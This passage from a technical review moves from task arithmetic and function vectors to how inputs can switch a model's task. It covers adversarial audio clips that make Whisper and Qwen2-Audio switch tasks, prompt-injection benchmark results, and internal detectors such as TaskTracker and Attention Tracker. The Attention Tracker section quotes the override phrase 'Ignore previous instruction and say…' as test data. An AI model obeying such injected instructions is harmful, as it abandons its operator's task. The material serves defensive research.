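Ilharco and colleagues also tested the method on a language model, GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned it on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before.

Analogies helped less. For Yelp sentiment, the smallest T5 language model scored 88.6% after fine-tuning on Amazon labels, 89.9% with the analogy and 91.1% after fine-tuning on Yelp labels. In the largest T5 model tested, the analogy added 0.1 percentage points.

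### Weight disentanglement

It is not obvious why adding weight changes should work in a nonlinear network. One early explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output is almost a linear function of the change. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

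$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; \theta_0 + \tau) = f(x; \theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$$

With all eight vectors added, one of the smaller CLIP models scored 71.4%, while its linear approximation scored 57.1%. If the explanation were right, the approximation would have done about as well as the real network.

They proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, and suppose that these sets don't overlap. A model is disentangled if

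$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k \tau_k\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each vector. In other words, each vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task's inputs.

The two-weight model meets this condition if its output on cars depends only on the first weight and its output on digits only on the second. But suppose its output on cars depends on the product of the weights. That product is 3 × 1 = 3 in the car specialist and 3 × 4 = 12 in the merged model, so adding the digit vector changes how the model treats cars. The two vectors are orthogonal in both cases, so orthogonality alone does not guarantee disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that an ideal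 model would have both properties because each task would rely on its own separate set of internal features.

To measure disentanglement, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took two tasks and counted how often adding the other task's vector changed the predicted label:

$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} P_{x \in D_t}\big[\hat{y}(x; \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) \neq \hat{y}(x; \theta_0 + \alpha_1 \tau_1 + \alpha_2 \tau_2)\big]$$

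Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. The error is 0 if the vectors never interfere and 2 if they always do. It does not measure accuracy, since a prediction can be wrong both before and after the addition. In CLIP, the error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when the strengths went above 1.

The linear approximation was less accurate than the real network but more disentangled, so the researchers fine-tuned the approximation directly. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on single tasks. The table compares normal and linearised fine-tuning, and lower is better in the last two columns. Accuracy on ImageNet was about the same for both methods.

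| CLIP version | Eight vectors added: normal | Eight vectors added: linearised | Removed task: normal | Removed task: linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 81.3% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 85.1% | 88.5% | 18.0% | 7.9% |

Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained separate ViT-B/32 models from random weights rather than pretrained ones, the models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. A single model made by adding their weight changes averaged 5.5%, about the same as an untrained model.

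### A merged model still has to select its task

The definition of disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. That is reasonable for cars and digits, which look nothing alike. CLIP also gets a list of possible labels with each image, which narrows down the task.

With language, however, "Egypt" can belong to both the capitals task and the French translation task, so the definition would require a merged model to answer both "Cairo" and "Égypte". The definition only makes sense if $x$ is the whole prompt, including the examples or instruction that set the task. The merged model then has to infer its task from the prompt, like any other multitask model. A weight-difference vector shows where training stored an ability, but not which ability the model is using at a given moment.

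Adding vectors can also fail when tasks are closely related. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on number theory and separately on counting and probability. Adding both vectors at full strength lowered accuracy on algebra problems from 61.3% to about 50%. They suggest that the two vectors change some of the same parts of the weights.

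### What the direction of a weight change reveals

Ilharco and colleagues found that weight-difference vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as two that involved reading digits. However, a more recent experiment suggests that the direction of a weight change may not identify the task.

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on AppWorld, a benchmark where a model operates simulated apps. One specialist trained on the easiest tasks and the other on tasks of medium difficulty. Their weight-difference vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. By comparison, two checkpoints from a single training run had a similarity of about 0.8, and random updates of the same shape had a similarity below 0.0001. The similarity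 between the specialists rose from 0.002 to 0.103 during training, so they learned something in common.

Yet the specialists were about equally good at the easiest tasks. The one that had practised them solved 31.6%, the other solved 29.8%, and the original model solved 15.8%. Two nearly orthogonal weight changes can apparently produce much the same improvement. It would be useful to compare two runs on the same tasks with different random seeds. If their similarity were also about 0.1, the specialists' low similarity would be weak evidence of how different their tasks were.

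McClendon also merged the specialists with two standard methods. The merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of the 168 test tasks, not significantly fewer than the 16.1% completed by a model trained on both sets of tasks. But the jointly trained model did significantly better on a score that gives partial credit, at 0.54 against 0.45 and 0.46. With one training run per model, these results are weak evidence that merging can replace joint training.

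When models share a starting point, their weight changes carry information about their training data. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, trained classifiers to predict from one layer's weights which image classes a model was trained on. When they first subtracted the pretrained weights, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 96.8% for ResNet models but stayed at 77.9% for DINO models.

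Models with different architectures have no weights in common to compare. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, instead compared what fine-tuning does to the outputs of models like CLIP. For each test image $x_i$ and text label $p_j$, they recorded the change in similarity between the two:

$$U_{ij} = \langle f_{\text{ft}}(x_i), g(p_j) \rangle - \langle f_{\text{pre}}(x_i), g(p_j) \rangle$$

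Here $f$ is the model's image encoder, before or after fine-tuning, and $g$ is its text encoder. Across six models, these tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.473 for the same task in different models, compared with 0.227 for different tasks in the same model. Park and Cho then edited a model to reproduce tables measured on other models. When they added two tasks this way, the edits gave 80% and 74% of the improvement from using the model's own tables. So a task has a partly consistent effect on what different models do, even though their weights share no common direction.

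### From weight changes to activation shifts

A change in the weights affects behaviour by changing the activations, so the two kinds of vector must be connected. The simplest case is a layer that computes $h = Wx$. Changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ shifts the output by $\Delta W x$, which depends on the input. Suppose

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The shift is (0, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (2, 0) for the input (0, 1). A steering vector adds the same shift for both inputs. To turn a weight change into a steering vector, researchers have to average its effect over many inputs, which discards the dependence on the input that disentanglement relies on.

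The average can still be useful. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) took a single training step on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured the average shift in its activations. The shift had a cosine similarity of 0.58 to a steering vector they built separately from true and false statements, and adding either one to the activations had a similar effect. They call these results preliminary, and the effect varied between layers. In their other experiments, on small transformers, the weight directions most useful for relearning a forgotten task changed substantially within 100 training steps, so a match after one step may not last through a full fine-tuning run.

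Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, converted complete fine-tuning runs. They trained three models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. If $s_k$ is the strength of weight change $k$, the steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average effect of a small increase in $s_k$ over $M$ prompts:

$$v_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h_\ell(x_m, s)}{\partial s_k} \bigg|_{s=0}$$

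With these vectors, the models showed the requested styles 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method and 78.2% when the researchers added the weight changes directly. A version with extra training to make the conversion more accurate reached 46.4%. The advantage over older methods was large in Qwen2.5-VL 3B (64.7% against 25.4%) and negligible in Gemma 4 E2B (32.0% against 31.3%).

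The conversion therefore lost much of the effect of the weight changes. This may be partly because the steering vectors acted at one layer, while the merged weights changed every layer. Writing style is also an easy case for a constant vector, because a style applies to every prompt in much the same way.

Lei and colleagues tried to connect the two spaces more directly. They looked for sparse autoencoder features especially active on number theory problems and kept only the part of the weight change along those features' directions. This removed about 97% of the vector's length. The table shows the effect on number theory accuracy.

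| Weight change applied | Layers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.6% |
| Complete | All 34 | 30.0% |
| Complete | 14 chosen using the features | 39.4% |
| Only the part along the features | The same 14 | 33.9% |

Only the 39.4% result is a statistically significant improvement. Lei and colleagues conclude that the features are good for finding which layers to edit but not for filtering the edit, because weight changes and activations have different geometries.

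The 97% loss is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The filtered versions are labeled "rank-3", which presumably means they keep three directions per layer. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so three random directions would keep about $\sqrt{3/2560}$, or 3.4%, of the length of a random matrix. The filtered versions kept 2.1% and 3.5%, depending on the autoencoder, so a loss of this size would be expected for almost any three directions. The filtered edit was also far smaller than the complete one, since the researchers applied them at similar strengths (0.70 and 0.80). Scaling both to the same length would show whether the filtered edit failed because of its direction or its size.

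### Function vectors before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The new weights might have overwritten the old ability, or the ability might remain but the prompt might no longer activate it. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used function vectors to distinguish these possibilities. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on one task after another, and extracted function vectors for four other tasks during this training.

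As a model got worse at a task, its function vector for that task generally moved away from the original vector, and when performance recovered, it tended to move back. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the vector's similarity to the original accounted for 87% of the variation in performance during one training sequence.

In one experiment, adding the original function vector back into the fine-tuned model improved HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task also raised the score, in one case from 39.5 to 49.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly leaves the old ability intact, but that the newly trained tasks overshadow it.

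The second result supports this conclusion better than the first. Function vectors can improve performance on prompts without examples even in models that have forgotten nothing, so some of the 7.3-point gain might have appeared in the original model too. But removing the new task's vector adds no information about the old task, so it would recover little if fine-tuning had erased the ability. The scores are still somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried adding the original vector at several layers and reported the best result.

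Forgetting was often worse when the prompt contained examples. After Llama 2 7B learned a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 58 to 47 without examples and from 59 to 24 with five examples. This suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model's way of setting its task from examples. Losing the ability to do the task would not easily explain the difference, since the model needs that ability with either kind of prompt.

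Jiang and colleagues then added two penalties to training. One discouraged changes in the outputs of the function-vector heads, and the other kept the model's answers close to those it gave when the task's original function vector was added. In Llama 2 7B, the penalties improved performance on general tasks by an average of 5.4 points without examples and 17.5 points with them, usually without reducing performance on the newly learned tasks by much.

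## How small an input can switch the task

An attacker usually controls only part of a model's input, such as a document to summarise or a recording to transcribe. Three questions help to judge how easily that part can switch the task: whether a compact state sets the task, whether untrusted input can change that state, and whether the task changes gradually or all at once.

### Why compactness alone does not make a model vulnerable

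Suppose a state $z$ sets the task, and the model computes it from trusted input $c$ (the operator's instructions) and untrusted input $u$ (a document). If the attacker can choose $u$ from a set $U$, such as all texts under 50 words, the states within reach are

$$R(c) = \{\, g(c, u) : u \in U \,\}$$

where $g$ is the computation that produces $z$. The attacker can switch the model to task B only if $R(c)$ contains a state that makes the model do B. Compactness means that $z$ consists of few numbers or sits in one place. It doesn't determine which values of $z$ the attacker can reach.

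For example, a model might store its task as a single number $z$, positive for summarising and negative for translating. The operator sets $c = 1$, and a document can contribute any value $u$ from −2 to 2. If $z = c$, no document can change the task. If $z = c + u$, the state is just as compact, but any document with $u < -1$ switches the task to translating.

Spreading the task state across many positions doesn't make a model safe either. Cheng and Zhang had to replace the states of all the example answers at once to switch some tasks, because the model held many copies of the task information. A sentence in the prompt could change all those copies together, since every later position can attend to it. A short text might therefore switch a task even when replacing the state at any single position would not.

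In an ordinary language model, instructions and documents pass through the same layers, and the last token can attend to both. The architecture does not stop a document from affecting the task, so any protection inside the model has to come from training.

### A sound clip that makes Whisper translate

Whisper receives its task token separately from the audio. Raina and Gales tested whether audio alone could override the token. They assumed an attacker who can add sound to a recording but cannot change the token. Using the model's weights, they optimised one short clip to play before any French recording, so that Whisper would translate into English while set to transcribe. They then tested the clip on recordings they had not used to make it.

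The table gives results for Whisper medium with clips of three strengths. "English" is the average probability that the output is English, according to a language detector. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Setting | Clip | English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | None | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe | Weak, 0.64 seconds | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe | Medium, 0.64 seconds | 62.4% | 11.0 |
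| Transcribe | Strong, 5.12 seconds | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate | None | 100% | 17.4 |

Besides varying the clips' length, Raina and Gales raised the loudness limit tenfold at each step. The rise from 43% to 62% came from loudness alone, but the rise to 98% could have come from loudness or length.

With the weak clip, Whisper produced English for about 43% of the recordings and French for the rest, and almost no outputs mixed the two languages. Raina and Gales conclude that the attack either switches Whisper fully into translation or leaves it in transcription.

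However, this result describes only the outputs, because no activations were measured. A decoder that has started a sentence in English tends to finish it in English, and a language detector is nearly certain about most complete sentences. An internal signal that grew gradually could therefore produce the same all-or-nothing outputs.

Clips for German, Russian and Korean also worked, with average probabilities of English between 95% and 98%, but the translations were worse than those from Whisper's own translation mode. For Russian, BLEU was 10.4 with the clip and 14.6 in translation mode. With the clip, 167 of the Russian recordings had translations that began "however, it is clear that", compared with one recording without it. The clip may have worked partly because Whisper decoded it as English words. An English opening would itself make the decoder more likely to continue in English,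 even if the clip did not change the state that the task token normally sets.

The clip is short to a listener, but it contains many numbers, all of which the optimisation could adjust. At Whisper's sampling rate, 0.64 seconds of audio contains 10,240 numbers and 5.12 seconds contains 81,920. The task token, by contrast, is a single choice from a short list.

### Switching a speech model that follows written instructions

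*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to Qwen2-Audio, which joins a Whisper encoder to a language model with about seven billion parameters. Users set the model's task with a written prompt. The researchers prompted it to translate English speech into French, but before the speech they played a 3.2-second clip that they had optimised to make the model produce an English transcript instead.

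Without the clip, the output had an average 81% probability of being French. With it, the probability of English was 96%, and the transcripts had a word error rate of 6–7%, close to the 5% the model achieved when asked to transcribe. The same clip worked when the prompt asked for Chinese, which had not appeared in the clip's training.

A further test makes this apparent change of task harder to interpret. The researchers asked the model to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French. They tried two versions of the clip, one optimised towards the model's own transcripts and one towards human transcripts.

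| Clip | Correct gender | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 82.2% |
| Based on the model's transcripts | 91.5% | 4.7% |
| Based on human transcripts | 55.6% | 1.3% |

With the first clip, the model still identified the speaker's gender but replied in English, so the clip changed only the output language. With the second, the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering, so the clip switched the task. A translation prompt cannot separate these effects, because translating English speech "into English" is transcription. The original attack has the same ambiguity, because an instruction to write English and an instruction to translate require the same output when Whisper receives French speech.

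Larger models may need longer clips. Ma and colleagues also made clips to silence Qwen2-Audio, which is about nine times larger than Whisper medium. A 0.64-second clip had been enough to silence Whisper medium but had no effect on Qwen2-Audio, while a 3.2-second clip silenced it almost every time. The two models differ in much besides size, so this is weak evidence that size is the reason. Making the clips required the model's weights, and the researchers did not test whether the clips work on models whose weights are secret.

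### Adversarial reprogramming of image classifiers

The idea of changing a network's task through its input predates these speech models. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used six ImageNet classifiers, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, to count squares. They placed a small image of white squares in the centre of a large pattern and optimised the pattern so that the classifier's answer gave the number of squares. For three squares, the classifier would answer "white shark", the third category on its list.

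One fixed pattern per classifier was enough for all the test images. The classifiers counted squares with at least 98% accuracy, read handwritten digits with 95–98% accuracy, and sorted small photographs into ten categories with 59–69% accuracy.

The pattern filled 98.5% of the input's area, because the image of squares was 36 pixels wide and the whole input was 299 pixels wide. The pattern contained about 264,000 adjustable colour values. Smaller and fainter patterns could also work, but less accurately.

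Elsayed and colleagues point out that the method depends on the network being nonlinear. If a linear model receives data $\tilde{x}$ and a pattern $\theta$, its output is

$$v_x^\top \tilde{x} + v_\theta^\top \theta$$

where $v_x$ and $v_\theta$ are fixed weights. Changing $\theta$ adds the same constant to the output for every image. It can make one answer more likely across the board, but it cannot change how the model processes the data. In a nonlinear network, the pattern can alter the effect of the data.

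The method does not always work. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tested 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. ImageNet classifiers reprogrammed to classify Arabic or Chinese digits reached 90–98% accuracy. But networks trained on Chinese digits reached only 19–22% when reprogrammed for Arabic digits, even though the tasks seem closely related.

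Their explanation is that a single pattern has to help with every image. For each image $i$, the gradient $g_i$ gives the direction in which changing the pattern would most increase the error. If the gradients point in different directions, a change that helps one image may harm another. They measure the agreement as

$$r = \frac{\lVert \bar g \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over $n$ images and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), so $r = 1/2$. For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the average is zero and so is $r$.

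Across the 14 cases, $r$ correlated at 0.98 with accuracy once the pattern was finished. The size of the pattern mattered less. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the pattern from 224 to 64 pixels across, about 8% of the image's area, one classifier's accuracy on Arabic digits fell from 90% to 77%.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that this measure has little predictive value. Before the optimisation, $r$ had no significant correlation with accuracy, and a correlation afterwards is unsurprising. They also dispute the earlier finding that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks. In their experiments on six architectures, networks with random weights could be reprogrammed to read digits if the normalisation layers were set up suitably. They proved a similar result for a simple two-layer network, and showed that some kinds of training can make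 such a network impossible to reprogram.

A network with random weights has no stored tasks to select from, so reprogramming can build a new computation out of whatever the weights happen to do. A task vector instead selects an ability the model already has. The 2018 results are therefore weak evidence about whether a short input can switch a language model between familiar tasks.

### Prompt injection as task switching by text

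Prompt injection is closer to that situation. The attacker needs no access to the weights and only has to describe a task the model can already do, in the same kind of text the operator uses.

How often such attacks succeed depends on the model and the test. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which agents carry out 40 realistic computing tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, in an isolated environment. The attacks hide instructions where the agent will come across them, including in files and terminal output. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. The judge's figures for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not their successors.

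The judge counted a run as compromised if the injected text influenced the agent's actions. An agent that leaked a password but still finished its assigned job would therefore count, so the rate of full task substitution may be lower than 19.6%.

More capable models were only slightly more resistant, with a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In a selection of cases with high success rates, extra warnings in the prompt reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Only the trusted input changed, so the same model can be much easier or harder to divert depending on what its operator tells it.

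Other tests give very different figures. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists published success rates from 13% to 98%, but its own multi-step browser attacks succeeded in none of 140 valid attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% for these attacks. An attacker who adapts to the model might do better. Nguyen and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested.

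Competing tasks can also divert models that reason at length before answering. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted an unrelated problem into each prompt, with an instruction to prioritise it. On a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89% to below 1%, and even a simple arithmetic problem was enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell less, from 99% to between 85% and 90%. Among the smaller Qwen3 models, the eight-billion-parameter model was generally easier to distract than the four-billion-parameter one.

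Zhang and colleagues also found that training on examples of these attacks can make a model much harder to divert, improving accuracy on some difficult distractors by more than 50 percentage points. They did not measure how compactly the models represent their tasks, so there is no reason to attribute the differences between models to compactness.

### How a little more evidence can flip the task

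A model may combine several pieces of evidence about its task, as in the weighted mixtures that Yan and colleagues studied. Suppose the context so far favours task A over task B by 99 to 1, and the model then reads several items that each favour B by 10 to 1. If it treats them as independent evidence, each one divides the odds for A by ten.

| Items favouring B | Odds of A to B | Probability of B |
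|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.99 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.099 to 1 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.0099 to 1 | 99% |

The first item has little visible effect, the second brings the odds to about even, and the third makes B about ten times as likely as A. On a logarithmic scale, every item moves the odds by the same amount. A model that always performs the more likely task would seem unaffected by the first item and then switch completely. A sudden change in its behaviour could therefore come from a steady change in its internal state.

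Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this kind of curve in real models. Their formula combines evidence from the prompt with the effect of a steering vector:

$$\log \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $m$ is the strength of the steering vector and $a$ its effect per unit, $N$ is the number of examples that favour B, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the first example. If $\alpha$ is above zero, later examples count for less. The model reaches even odds when

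$$N^* = \left( -\frac{b + a m}{\gamma} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example above, using base-10 logarithms, $b$ is about −2, $\gamma$ is 1 and there is no steering. Reaching even odds takes two items if $\alpha = 0$ and four if $\alpha = 0.5$. A steering vector that adds 1 to the sum would reduce the number to one in either case. The effects of steering and text can therefore add up, so a change too weak to switch the behaviour alone may leave the model much closer to switching.

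Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested it on steering strengths left out of the fit. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Most of the tests concerned personas rather than tasks, such as answering questions as a narcissist would. But the same kind of curve appeared when the model had to learn new meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", which is closer to a change of task. The researchers fitted averages over many prompts, so the model's behaviour on a single prompt may be less predictable.

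Whisper's results would fit this account if recordings differ in how strongly they favor transcription. A stronger clip would then push more recordings past the point where the two tasks are equally likely, and Whisper would switch tasks fully on each recording that passed it. Nobody has tested this explanation on Whisper.

On this account, untrusted text with little influence can still switch the task if there is enough of it. If training reduced the weight of each item from 10:1 to 1.1:1, it would take 49 items to make B the more likely task. If the model gave the text no weight, no number of items would be enough.

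Some models combine evidence differently. The small GPT-2 model that Xiong and colleagues trained divided its predictions between tasks roughly in proportion to the number of examples of each. Given 97 examples of A and three of B, such a model would assign B a probability of about 3%, and its behaviour would change gradually as the mix of examples changed.

### Whether a hijack acts on the task vector

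Compact task representations may help explain how a short text can hijack a model. In experiments with short tasks on open models, a single vector can set the task. It follows from the architecture that the model computes this vector from its context, which may include text from an attacker. A short text might therefore produce the vector for the attacker's task. Successful injections show that short texts can divert a model, but they don't show that this happens through a task vector.

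Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, come closest to testing this. They told five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to act as a company's customer service agent, then sent messages meant to divert them. When a model complied with one, the researchers replaced its state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs in which it had resisted.

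Changing Qwen3-4B's internal state had little effect in the first half of the network, but at layer 24 of 36 it made the model resist a direct attack in about 90% of cases. Changing the 2,560-dimensional state along only eight directions still made the model resist in 81% of cases. A small part of the state can therefore control whether this model gives in to a direct attack.

The effect was much weaker in less uniform conditions. On two collections of more varied attacks, the patch worked in about 12% of cases. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, patching in the average state from resistant runs worked no better than a random vector of the same size. But a state taken from direct attacks worked in 95.5% of cases on a smaller set of hidden instructions, so the weaker results may partly reflect a poor choice of patch. In agents, patching one token did not control the behaviour.

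Even the strong result is about whether the model complies or refuses, not which task it performs. The customer service agent was supposed to decline unrelated requests, so a patch that triggered a refusal would count as a success whether or not it restored the original task. One control suggests that refusal matters. For attacks disguised as stories or role-play, patching in the average state from ordinary customer questions worked in 42% of cases, while patching in the state from runs that resisted the attack worked in 96.5%. If restoring the customer service task were enough, the patch from ordinary questions should have worked more often, although a keyword search for refusals could have missed some of its successes.

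*IterInject* (2026) reports that swapping hidden states in Qwen3.5-27B rarely changed the outcome of attacks on an agent, while blocking attention changed it more often. An agent's diversion from its task may depend on information that later tokens keep retrieving from the injected text.

No study appears to have measured a task vector while an attack was switching the task, so the link between compactness and hijacking is an inference. To test it, researchers could extract vectors for the assigned task and the attacker's task from clean prompts, then track how close the model's state comes to each during an attack. They could also restore the assigned task's vector while leaving the attacker's text in the prompt. If the model then resumed the assigned task rather than just refusing, that would be good evidence that the attack worked through the task vector.

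## How detectors look for a switched task in activations

Since 2024, researchers have built several detectors that look inside a model for signs of prompt injection. Most read either the residual stream at the last token or the attention weights from that token back to earlier text. A small classifier or a threshold turns these numbers into a decision, usually before the model starts its answer.

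### TaskTracker

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced TaskTracker, which detects task drift. They define task drift as any departure from the user's task caused by external text, even if the departure is harmless. TaskTracker records the model's activations after the user's task alone and after the task plus the retrieved text, then examines the difference.

Both recordings use a priming prompt. It tells the model to start by listing the requests it is about to carry out, and it ends with "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". The model never writes the list. TaskTracker takes the residual stream at the last token, where the list would begin. If $u$ is the user's task, $d$ the external text and $T$ the priming prompt wrapped around them, then the difference at layer $\ell$ and the probe's output are

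$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(T(u, d)) - h_\ell(T(u)), \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \Delta_\ell + b)$$

The probe is a logistic regression. It learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts its linear score into a probability that the text contains an injected task.

The next table is an invented example with two-dimensional states, $w = (0, 3)$ and $b = -3$.

| User's task | State after task alone | External text | State after both | Difference | Probe's output |
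|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | (1, 1) | Clean | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 5% |
| Summarise | (1, 1) | Poisoned | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | 95% |
| Translate | (1, 5) | Clean | (2, 5) | (1, 0) | 5% |
| Translate | (1, 5) | Poisoned | (2, 7) | (1, 2) | 95% |

A linear probe on the states after both inputs would fail here because the four states lie on one line in the order clean, poisoned, clean, poisoned, so no single boundary separates the clean states from the poisoned ones. Subtracting the first recording removes the part that depends on the user's task, which makes clean and poisoned text easy to separate.

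For training, Abdelnabi and colleagues paired questions and general tasks, such as translation, with Wikipedia paragraphs from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They made poisoned versions by inserting a second task at the beginning, middle or end of a paragraph. This gave 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. The inserted tasks were ordinary instructions and trivia questions, with no deliberate attacks.

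The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind. Its injected tasks came from sources that were not in the probes' training data, and they included coding requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). The table gives the AUC of a separate probe at each of five layers.

| Layer | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 14B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
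|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0.616 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 0.738 | 0.668 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.968 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| 23 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| 31 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.994 |

All six models exceed 0.99 at their best layer. In the 70B model, the signal weakens in later layers and falls to 0.933 at layer 79.

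The clean test texts came from HotPotQA, while many of the poisoned ones came from SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, so the source of the text could have affected these scores. Smaller tests on Phi-3 3.8B avoid this problem. In one, the user's question and the injected question were both about the same SQuAD paragraph, and the AUC was still 0.999. In another, the clean texts contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but as part of the prose ("you may be wondering…"). The AUC was only 0.577 at layer 7 but rose to 0.997 at layer 23. Activations in the later layers evidently differ between a question addressed to the model and one that the text merely mentions.

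### Whether TaskTracker detects a switch

A second version of TaskTracker uses a small neural network to map the two recordings to new vectors. Training moves clean examples close to the user's task and poisoned ones further away, and the distance is the score. Abdelnabi and colleagues used this version to compare injections the model had carried out with ones it had refused or ignored, as judged by GPT-4, and found similar distances. A high score therefore indicates that the model has encountered an injected task, but not that it has switched to it.

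The score depends on how the prompt tells the model to treat instructions. The researchers asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 old chatbot conversations, which contain many requests. With a plain prompt, the average distance was 1.15, between the usual values for clean text (0.55) and poisoned text (1.57). When the prompt emphatically told the model to ignore requests in the conversation, the distance fell to 0.54. A detector that only looked for instructions in the text would have given each conversation the same score under both prompts.

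Abdelnabi and colleagues say they don't know what the activations capture, which might be the meaning of the tasks or structural features, such as an instruction appearing where data should be. They think the good results in early layers may favour the structural explanation. The priming prompt asks for the model's tasks, so a task vector could plausibly form at its last token, but a probe cannot show that the activations there determine which task the model performs.

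### Attention Tracker

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at attention instead. In some heads, the last token of an ordinary prompt attends strongly to the user's instruction. When the data contains an injection, part of this attention moves to the injected text, a shift they call the distraction effect. Attacks that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the instruction.

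To find the affected heads, Hung and colleagues used an instruction to say a random word, followed by 30 sentences written by GPT-4. They made attacked versions by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say…" with another word. For each head, they measured the last token's total attention to the instruction. They kept a head if

$$(\mu_N - k\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\sigma_A) > 0$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation on normal prompts, $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are those on attacked prompts, and $k = 4$.

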